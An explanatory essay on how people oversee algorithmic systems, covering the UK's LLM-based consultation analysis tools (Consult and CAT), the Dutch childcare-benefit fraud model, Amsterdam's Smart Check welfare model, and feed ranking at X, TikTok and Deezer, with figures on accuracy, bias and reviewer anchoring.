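The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built the government's main tool, Consult. An official transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*, describes it as a chain of instructions to a large language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model first classes each answer as for or against the proposal. It then lists the topics in each batch of answers, merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Finally, the model goes through the answers again and assigns each one to any themes it mentions.

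Officials can add, merge, split or reword themes before the model assigns answers to them. Afterwards, a reviewer can open an answer beside the list of themes, see which ones Consult has chosen, and change the selection.

### The F1 score

The published evaluations mostly report an F1 score, which measures how closely two sets of labels match. Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer about cosmetic injections mentions cost, safety and training, and Consult has ticked only cost and safety. Both ticks are right, so Consult's precision (the share of its ticks that are correct) is 1. It found two of the three themes, so its recall (the share of the correct themes that it found) is 2/3. The F1 score combines the two:

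F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.8

Evaluators average this score over all the answers. If the reviewer had ticked only cost and safety and Consult had added training, the score would also have been 0.8, so F1 does not distinguish between missing an argument and inventing one. Evaluators who use F1 also treat the reviewer as correct, although careful people often disagree about what an answer means.

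### Cosmetic procedures in Scotland

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which asked six questions about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures and received about 2,000 responses. Six expert reviewers divided the answers between them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.76. Reviewers changed nothing in 60 percent of answers, and the median review took 23 seconds.

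The reviews were quick but plausible, because many answers were short. Answers reviewed in 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which most people can read in about 12 seconds. That leaves a similar time to compare the answer with a list of 10 to 18 themes. Reviewers also added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so they were not simply approving the AI's choices.

Makinson and colleagues say these changes had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which matters more for policy than exact counts. On average, themes moved by about one place. But in the question they use as an illustration, the top two themes swapped, so a minister who asked for the most common argument would have got a different answer. Consult found theme A in 318 answers and theme B in 277, while the reviewers found A in 250 and B in 329.

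The more serious problem was that Consult often missed reasons that were not on the list. It marked only 47 answers as "Other", the label for such reasons, while reviewers used the label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Without the check, officials would have read that roughly 250 people had given no reason when a reviewer thought they had.

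Some of these labels were mistakes by reviewers, who also used "Other" for answers that were simply negative. The officials who had approved the themes were also partly at fault. They had worked from a short list and a longer one, with only three sample answers per theme at first, and had found the work exhausting. When they reread the "Other" answers, they decided that Consult's original long list had covered most of them, and advised other departments to change the themes less. That may be good advice, but this also means that even experts had trouble seeing what a list lacked before they read the answers.

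### Water companies and disability benefits

In 2025 Consult sorted answers for a review of the water industry in England and Wales. DSIT's press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the work. At the Scottish checking pace, they could check about 3,400 answers in that time.

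The evaluation compared Consult with two groups of reviewers. Consult's F1 score was 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The press release also says that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83 percent of the time, whereas the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. This second comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

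A larger trial followed at the Department for Work and Pensions, which was consulting on changes to health and disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 answers. In the main phase, they changed nothing for 73 percent of answers and took a median of 19 seconds on each. Consult scored 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, while two reviewers who checked the same answers in an earlier phase scored 0.710 when compared with each other. *Consult Evaluation* concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

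However, all of these reviewers started from Consult's ticks. If two people separately edit the same draft and each changes three words, with no overlap, each version differs from the draft by three words and from the other version by six. Both versions are closer to the draft than to each other, whether the draft was good or mediocre. If Consult had made many obvious mistakes, both reviewers would have corrected them in the same way and ended up closer to each other. The result is decent evidence that obvious mistakes were uncommon, but not that Consult classifies answers as well as a person who starts from a blank form.

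The scores also varied widely for answers sent through a campaign website. Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, then about 0.86 against a single reviewer in the next phase. The evaluation calls this increase encouraging but does not explain it. A jump that large suggests that something besides Consult's accuracy changed, such as the theme list or how reviewers used it.

### Anchoring on the AI's first answer

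The Department for Transport developed its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes two kinds of test. In the blind test, people assigned themes to about 9,100 answers without seeing CAT's work, and CAT scored 0.75 against their choices. In the live test, social researchers saw CAT's choices for 720 answers and changed any they disagreed with. CAT then scored 0.93. Its lowest score for any question in the live test (0.91) was higher than its highest in the blind test (0.90).

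The live reviewers may have been anchoring, which means staying close to the first answer they saw, and the department acknowledges this risk. But the gap between 0.75 and 0.93 does not measure anchoring, because the tests used different questions, theme lists and reviewers. Crowd workers did most of the blind coding, while the live reviewers were professionals.

An annex to the evaluation gives a closer comparison using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows the annex's results beside those from an early test of Consult, in which two policy advisers and the AI labelled the same answers and a senior colleague decided what was correct.

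| Test | What people worked from when compared with the AI | AI's agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Consult test (share of answers matching the senior colleague) | Original answers | 62% | 70–73% |
| CAT, transport strategy question (kappa) | Original answers | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| CAT, eight questions coded by crowd workers (kappa) | Original answers | 0.37–0.56 | 0.34–0.54 |
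| CAT, survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine (kappa) | CAT's choices | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Consult, disability benefits (F1) | Consult's choices | 0.82 | 0.71 |

When professionals worked from the original answers, they agreed with each other more than with the AI. When they edited the AI's choices, they agreed with the AI more than with each other. The crowd workers are an exception, since CAT agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other on all eight questions. The comparisons with professionals are also small, with only 50 answers to each of the two CAT questions, and the early test used an older version of Consult. Despite these limits, the pattern is what would be expected if the professionals anchored on the AI's choices.

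People do the same with each other's work. Two of the department's researchers independently coded 50 answers to the transport strategy question and reached a kappa of 0.77. For two more questions, each researcher coded one alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's coding, and agreement rose to 0.99. The questions may have been easier, but the change from coding to reviewing probably explains part of the rise.

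Anchoring is not always harmful, since a reviewer may accept a reasonable label that she would not have chosen herself. But she may also accept a wrong one, so the share of answers that reviewers left unchanged is a poor measure of how many errors remain. To find out, evaluators could give all reviewers the same answers and hide the AI's choices from a random half of them. Neither the transport nor the benefits evaluation did this.

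### The case for using AI

The old method also has serious faults. Analysts usually draw up a list of themes from the first 100 or 200 answers, so they can miss a theme too. For very large consultations, some departments do not analyse every answer. In the early Consult test, the two advisers chose identical themes only 62 percent of the time. They also made procedural errors, such as skipping an answer or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of 1,200 cases.

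Analysing one consultation manually can also take several months and cost up to £100,000, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation. CAT had analysed about 200,000 answers by the time of the evaluation, saving an estimated 15,000 hours compared with having people code them all.

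Officials can spend some of the time saved on working out what the answers mean for the policy. Reviewers in Scotland said they had done this, and that Consult's themes were less influenced by their own expectations. The case for these tools seems strong when the answers are short and the arguments are common. A human team would also make mistakes, and it rarely matters whether 300 or 330 people mentioned safety.

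### What an agreement score cannot show

Suppose one of 2,000 respondents points out that a draft law would accidentally ban a treatment for burns. That answer could matter more than all the others. If the AI files it under "safety" or leaves it uncategorised, the average F1 score falls by at most 0.0005.

CAT has a feature for finding "golden insights", meaning rare points that matter for policy. According to the evaluation, it found 90 percent of them. But the evaluators measured this against a final list that officials made by reviewing CAT's suggestions and reading a random sample of answers, so a point that CAT missed and that was not in the sample does not count as a miss.

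Such a sample is unlikely to include rare points. In one of the department's examples, officials read 120 of 5,000 answers, enough to be 95 percent confident of seeing every theme that appears in at least 5 percent of answers. If five people make an important point, there is about an 11 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

If 2 percent of respondents write in a way the AI never understands, and it scores 0.80 on everyone else, the overall score is still 0.78. The benefits trial checked for gaps of this kind and found almost the same scores for people with and without a disability or health condition. This is reassuring about disabled people as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about particular groups, such as people with a learning disability. The transport evaluation also found no systematic differences between groups, but its roughly 1,200 participants came from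 an online recruitment site, and only seven had no formal qualifications.

Themes missing from the list are the hardest to measure. In the benefits trial, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5 percent of answers, and the evaluation took this as a sign that the list was complete enough. The list probably was complete enough for common themes, but 4.5 percent of the 70,738 answers in the main phase is about 3,200, each making a substantive point the list did not cover.

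A high score also doesn't show that the answers came from the public. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the health department classed 77 percent of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as the work of bots, and that almost all of these bot responses opposed restrictions on vapes. The department excluded them. If it had kept them, even a tool that sorted every response correctly would have given ministers a count of mostly fake opinions.

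### An overseer who learns from the tool

In May 2025 the government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every answer. According to DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, officials will still use an interactive dashboard to review the themes and how Consult sorts answers into them.

An official who opens the theme "cost" on the dashboard and reads the answers under it will notice any that are not about cost, but not an answer about cost that Consult filed under "training". She can therefore check the tool's precision this way but not its recall. Nor will this check show her that a theme she needs is missing. Searching the original answers for particular words would help, provided she already knows what to look for.

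The official who oversees the tool therefore learns much of what she knows about the consultation from the tool. Officials used to read the answers themselves, or could ask an analyst who had read them.

The Department for Transport tested whether the model's own confidence could be used to warn users about doubtful labels, but found that the model gave near-certain confidence to every label, including those that reviewers thought wrong. CAT instead shows a margin of error around the number of people who mention each theme. This margin estimates how much the figure would vary with a different set of respondents, not how much it would change if a person had read the answers.

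Respondents cannot easily correct the tool's mistakes because they do not see how it labelled their answers. According to DSIT's record, there is no appeals process because Consult makes no decisions. That is true in a narrow sense, but a misread answer will remain misread unless someone corrects it.

Officials can also get different evidence from the same documents depending on how they set up the AI. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge University tried four ways of using language models to analyse 63 United Nations texts. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that they found no technical criterion for choosing between the four methods. Someone has to make that choice, and an official who receives only the finished summary can easily overlook it.

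### Going back to the original answers

The most useful check in these projects is the random sample of answers that officials must read before they approve CAT's themes. They must read more if they keep finding themes that CAT missed. The sample does not depend on CAT's categories, so it can reveal common themes that CAT left out. Users reported spending an average of 160 minutes per 100 answers on this review, or about 96 seconds per answer, roughly four times the median in Scotland. Checking how CAT assigns answers to themes is optional. The department thinks officials' time is better spent on the themes and on reading answers for the final report.

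This seems the right priority for common arguments. To find rare ones, officials could also read a sample of the answers that the tool assigned to no theme or marked as giving no reason, since many of the arguments missed in Scotland were in those answers.

The water review had people analyse the submissions most likely to contain detailed technical arguments. The Independent Water Commission (2025) says its policy experts individually analysed the long documents that water companies, regulators and campaign groups sent in, and used AI to help find themes in answers to the questionnaire. More than 96 percent of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns, so reading each one would often have meant reading the same points again. But an engineer who filled in the questionnaire as a private citizen was less likely than a water company to have a person read their response carefully.

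Participants can check the summary themselves if they are still in the room when it is produced. Consultation Guru's blog post *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a European product that records small group discussions and produces an analysis before people leave, so that they can challenge it. This would be harder with 50,000 respondents, although a department could email them the themes it had assigned to their answers.

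Outsiders could test a summary if they had the original answers. The minister told Parliament that it was for the Commission, not the government, to decide whether to publish the submissions to the water review (Hardy, 2025, *Independent Water Commission*).

There is still time to build such checks into Consult. The government plans a full rollout across departments in 2027, and demand exceeds capacity, according to its guidance page *Consult* (2026). Councils have piloted a separate tool, PlanAI, on consultations about local development plans. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that they found it most valuable with clear governance, well-structured data and professional oversight.

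## Fraud scores in Dutch welfare

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a computer model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check by hand. Over several years the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the scandal. While the facts were still coming out, Amsterdam began work on its own fraud model, Smart Check. The city designed it to be fair, tested it for years and abandoned it in 2023. Both systems had human oversight on paper, because an official looked at each application the model flagged.

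### How the childcare model scored parents

The Dutch state pays part of a family's childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96 percent for some low earners. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so a mistake on the form can leave the family owing money. About 583,000 households receive the benefit.

The most detailed account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published in July 2020. The tax authority trained the model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect, which produced a scorecard with points for each of several dozen indicators. Each month the model scored every application, and the 100 with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check.

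One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer was worth 8 points and the other minus 1. The director of the benefits office told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the score but could not alone produce a high one. The regulator found that the model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch, although a press article in the AI Incident Database lists dual nationality as a risk indicator.

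Nationality is partly relevant to the benefit, because foreigners can claim it only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It gave a German nurse who was entitled to the benefit the same points for nationality as someone living in the country unlawfully. The regulator concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister, who is responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data, Computable reports.

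The tax authority dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because an official who reviewed applications had objected to it.

### A high score without reasons

The officials who reviewed the applications could not have objected, because they did not know which indicators had produced a score. The tax authority confirmed this to the regulator in writing.

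An official could still check whether an application was correct. She would usually ask the parent for documents, and if they were in order she released the payment, including any arrears. But she could not check whether the model had picked the parent for a good reason. Suppose it picked one family because they claimed for more hours of care than the nursery seemed to offer, and another mainly because the mother was not Dutch. Both files looked the same to the official, although a phone call to the nursery might settle the first case and there was nothing to investigate in the second.

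So she had to search the whole file, and almost anyone's paperwork can contain a late payment or a missing signature. Finding one would seem to confirm the score even if the two were unrelated. If the file then went into the training data as an incorrect application, the model would become more likely to pick similar parents.

Green would doubt that showing officials the reasons for a score would have solved the problem. He cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong ones. But those experiments measured the quality of people's decisions. In the childcare case, an explanation could have served a simpler purpose by showing an official that the state was raising people's fraud scores for being foreign.

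Parents had even less information. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that those who asked what was wrong with their application, or which evidence was missing, often got no answer. The model was only part of the reason, because an official who did not know why the score was high could still have told a mother that her contract lacked a signature.

### The harm that did not come from the model

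Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives the algorithm a "leading role" in the scandal. Amnesty International, although its report is about the model, calls it a "small but important" aspect. The numbers favour Amnesty. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 7,200 in six years. If that rate held throughout, and every one of those selections led to a false accusation of a different parent, it would account for about a fifth of the 35,000 or so parents whom the authority wrongly accused. (Staff occasionally looked up the scores in other fraud investigations as well, so the model may have had some influence beyond its own selections.)

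Officials also singled out applicants by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

Most of the financial damage came from the repayment rules. A missing signature, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share of the costs, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. This hit poor families hardest because they had received the most. On childcare costs of €12,000, a family on the highest subsidy rate would have to repay €11,520, and a family on the lowest rate about €4,000.

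If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. The fraud work had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave managers a reason to be harsh. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice.

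Even if the model had flagged only applications with real mistakes, a parent with a missing signature would still have owed the full amount. The model made people without a Dutch passport more likely to face these repayment rules.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted software to make this first selection instead of the caseworker, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find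 more errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that builds a score from separate contributions that a person can inspect, and Smart Check flagged any score above 0.56.

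Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after the algorithm flagged an application. An enforcement officer first checked whether the application needed investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated and gave advice, and an employee from another department made the decision. The city also trained staff and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias.

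The weak point was the training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

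The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its personal data commission all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. The city used fewer variables and dropped age in response to the council's comments. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

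This objection would apply even to a perfectly fair and accurate model, which would still score 100 people to find three. The city could reply that caseworkers already looked at all 100, and that Smart Check was meant to spare most of them an investigation. A bias test could not resolve the dispute, which was about whether people who ask for help should have to accept automated suspicion.

### Four measures of the same bias

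In 2022 the city ran the model on about eleven months of real applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. This bias was visible only in the totals for each group. Nationality was not among the 15 characteristics, so an officer who read the explanation of a single score would have found nothing objectionable.

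How large the bias looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants who needed no investigation but got a flag | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

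The model was harsher on foreigners by the first three measures but harsher on the Dutch by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures conflict in this way whenever the groups differ in the share of people who need investigation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants need it in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another, and that a model flags 80 percent of them in each group and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. In the first group, 90 of the 170 flags are wrong, or 53 percent. In the second, 80 of 240 are wrong, or 33 percent.

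The city chose the second measure in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases of non-Western applicants with real errors and more weight to those without errors. For Western applicants it did the reverse. The gap in wrong flags almost disappeared, but the gap in the last measure widened, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not thought to check.

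The city measured its caseworkers the same way, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The retrained model looked fairer than the caseworkers and, in internal tests, was 20 percent more accurate.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran for a few months in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners.

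The sources disagree about how the city compared the model with caseworkers. In the account published by the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The city's register entry fits the Lighthouse Reports version better. If that version is right, the city compared the model's results with caseworkers' earlier ones, and a change in who applied could explain part of the difference.

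The model probably raised too many flags because it was trained on data in which more than half of cases deserved investigation, which led it to overestimate the number of such cases among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold could have corrected this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If half the applicants had been women, and the model had wrongly flagged 98 of them and 80 men, the gap would be about 22 percent, but a gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in seven even with an unbiased model. Investigators' judgements may also have contributed, because a flag counts as wrong when they find it unjustified. If they clear women more readily than men, flags on women will be counted as wrong more often, whoever raises them.

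Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that it was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

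Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had just measured. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists its advantages as treating groups more equally and selecting better than staff.

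### What Green wants agencies to do first

Green proposes institutional oversight as an alternative to relying on reviewers. Under this approach, an agency must complete two stages before it uses an algorithm for important decisions.

In the first stage the agency writes a report to justify the algorithm. It starts with red lines, meaning uses that are unacceptable however accurate the software is. Green gives the examples of facial recognition and predictive policing, which many scholars and communities want to ban. If the use crosses no red line, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must pass tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and the agency must be able to measure the outcome properly. The code, the training data and the development process must also be open to scrutiny.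 The higher the stakes, the stricter the standard. Green combines the two considerations as follows:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

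If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the planned human review works. Green suggests testing it in laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal basic problems, and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency should assume that review will fail until the evidence shows otherwise. It also needs a plan to monitor reviewers after launch, for example by checking whether their overrides differ by race.

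In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to explain a surveillance technology at a public meeting and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could use the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must respond to comments. If something goes wrong later, the leaders who signed the justification have to defend it and cannot simply blame a clerk.

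### How the proposal fares in the two cases

The childcare model should have failed the first stage. The tax authority had not assessed the model's effects on human rights, outsiders could not examine it, and officials who received only a score could hardly have shown that they were able to review it.

The second stage might not have stopped it. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, political choices had pushed the benefits office towards fighting fraud since 2011. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. A parliament that wanted to be tough on fraud could well have approved a fraud model in 2013. A report about the model also might not have mentioned the rule that a family could lose its entire benefit over one missing signature, because that rule was already in force.

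Public approval also depends on honest information. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The director of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019, after the regulator had opened an investigation.

Amsterdam did much of what Green asks. It tested for bias, consulted outsiders, published a description and gave journalists several versions of the model. But the project had no public approval. The Participation Council could object to the project but not block it, and the elected city council heard of it only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Green would also have wanted evidence about the reviewers, perhaps from a trial in which the city gave officers some deliberately wrong flags and counted how many they rejected.

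A vote in March 2023 might still have favoured Smart Check, because the evidence available then showed it to be more accurate and less biased than caseworkers. Its faults appeared only when the city used it on new applicants, and the city found them because officers had examined the flagged cases and recorded which flags were wrong. A justification written before use is therefore not enough. An agency also needs reviewers whose findings reach someone with the power to stop the system, and it should decide in advance how large a gap between groups would make it stop, because otherwise a manager who believes in the project can keep asking for another year.

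Amsterdam's experience shows that a public body can stop a flawed system before it becomes a scandal. The effort took more than four years and cost about €500,000 in staff time and other expenses, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the model had worked as planned, it would have recovered this money in about three months. But few agencies could put that much time and money into every algorithm they use. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought the city could have hired people to have personal contact with residents instead.

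Human oversight also took political will. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and it suspended the model only after journalists had investigated.

Some Dutch critics now want to end data-driven profiling altogether. In June 2026 a state commission set up after the childcare scandal advised the government to do so, as Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports. Amnesty wants a legal ban and wants agencies to stop using risk profiles without waiting for one, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*. A ban would be quicker than years of testing and would not depend on each agency's good intentions.

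But a ban on profiling would leave officials' prejudices in place. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at UWV, another Dutch benefits agency, which found that the fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. Whether or not software contributed to those fines, the analysis was the kind of evidence that institutional oversight is supposed to produce. The agency's board had had it since December 2025, yet in October 2026 the minister was still asking for a thorough investigation.

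Even an algorithm that passes every test will flag some people wrongly. Smart Check's designers wanted to spread those mistakes evenly between groups, but that doesn't help someone who is wrongly flagged and has to hand over her bank statements. Green's procedure is for deciding whether an agency may use the algorithm, and it leaves individual cases to whoever handles the file. A parent in the childcare scandal needed a letter saying which signature was missing, time to supply it, and a debt no larger than the amount in dispute.

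## Feeds and recommendations, where there is no single decision to review

In the summer of 2023, users of the social network X could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed of posts picked and ordered by an algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would have seen in each feed. About 27% of posts in the chronological feed came from news organisations, compared with about 11% in the algorithmic feed.

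When Amsterdam's Smart Check flagged an applicant, an official could open the applicant's file, but there is no similar file for the 15 or so news posts that a user of X did not see. No reviewer could say which of those posts the algorithm should have shown the user.

### How a feed ranks posts

A feed algorithm typically starts by gathering candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and popular posts from strangers. It then predicts how likely she is to react to each post, such as by liking or commenting on it, based on what she and similar users did before. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that reflects how much the platform values that reaction, adds up the results to get a score for each post, and sorts the posts by score.

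Suppose there are three candidates and a like has a weight of 1. The table shows what happens if the platform raises the weight of a comment from 1 to 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening video | 20% | 1% | 21 (first) | 30 (third) |
| Report on the city budget | 12% | 3% | 15 (second) | 42 (second) |
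| Angry post about a politician | 6% | 5% | 11 (third) | 56 (first) |

Any comment weight above 4 reverses the original order. An engineer might raise the weight for a good reason, such as wanting more conversation, without seeing the angry post.

### Why case-by-case review does not fit

The maker of a gardening video would not appeal because a feed ranked it third. The maker does not know where the video appeared in each user's feed, and third place is not a mistake that a reviewer could correct. Users can complain when a platform removes or hides a post for breaking a rule, but ordinary ranking involves no claim that a post broke a rule.

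Ranking affects users through the whole series of items it shows them. TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of whatever a user watches, and for some users that means video after video about sadness or body image. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that this repetition can do harm even if every video complies with TikTok's rules. In that case, a moderator who checked the videos one at a time would correctly approve all of them.

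People make decisions about a feed in advance and for millions of users at once. They choose its objective, such as time spent in the app or satisfaction in surveys, set the weights, and decide what to exclude. They also choose what to measure afterwards, which determines which problems they can notice.

TikTok uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid recommending a run of similar videos on sensitive themes. Its 2025 risk report rates the remaining risk as "Medium", but according to Isola, the evidence for that rating includes figures on videos removed for breaking TikTok's rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. The dispersion models deal with videos that TikTok allows, so removal figures do not show whether a teenager still gets one sad video after another.

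### Editors who fix positions or set weights

Newsrooms have always ranked stories to choose what goes on the front page. When software orders the stories in a news app, editors can keep some control by reserving the top positions for stories they pick, or by giving each story a rating that the software uses when ranking it. Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, has used such ratings.

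Ratings are easier to apply to a long feed, but they can stop having the effect an editor intended without her noticing. Suppose each comment adds 10 points to a post's score, and the editor gives the budget report 20 extra points, which raises it from 42 to 62 and puts it above the angry post. If engineers later raise the comment weight to 20, the report scores 92 and the angry post 106, so the angry post ranks higher again even though the editor's rating has not changed.

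A reserved position in the feed does not depend on the ranking weights, and an editor can check three reserved stories as carefully as she would check a front page. For the rest of the feed, she needs overall figures, such as the share of readers who saw any foreign news that week.

Editors also need to know whether the stories they promote teach readers anything. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 social media users, tested five alternative ranking algorithms, including one designed to increase people's knowledge of the news. Political knowledge was one of the experiment's ten main outcomes, but it was not among the three that changed significantly.

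### Deezer's rule for AI-generated music

The French streaming service Deezer supervises its recommendations with a rule that people wrote and software applies. It has labelled fully AI-generated tracks since June 2025. It also keeps them out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, according to MusicRadar's *A first step in making sure*. Listeners can still search for and play them. In October 2026 the company announced a switch for filtering AI music, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

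Deezer could not realistically use human reviewers to identify AI-generated tracks. It receives 75,000 of them a day, or 44 percent of the total, according to MusicRadar, which implies about 170,000 tracks a day in all. If each lasts three minutes, about 1,200 people would have to listen for seven hours a day. Most of them would also do the job badly, since 97 percent of the 9,000 adults in a survey that Deezer (2025) commissioned could not tell AI music from human-made tracks, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. People can still usefully write the rule, test the detector and hear complaints.

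Writing the rule takes judgement. "Fully AI-generated" does not cover a song whose singer used AI only for the drums, and Deezer could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the roughly 95,000 other tracks that arrive each day, about 35,000 tracks a year would lose their recommendations. That would do little harm to a famous band but could ruin a new one. The label at least lets a musician see what happened and object, which she could not do if an algorithm had ranked her low.

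By October, AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads to Deezer on peak days but only 1 to 3 percent of streams, according to the company. Perhaps few people want to hear them, or few find them because Deezer does not recommend them. The company could find out which by recommending them to a small random group of listeners.

### What EU law requires of large platforms

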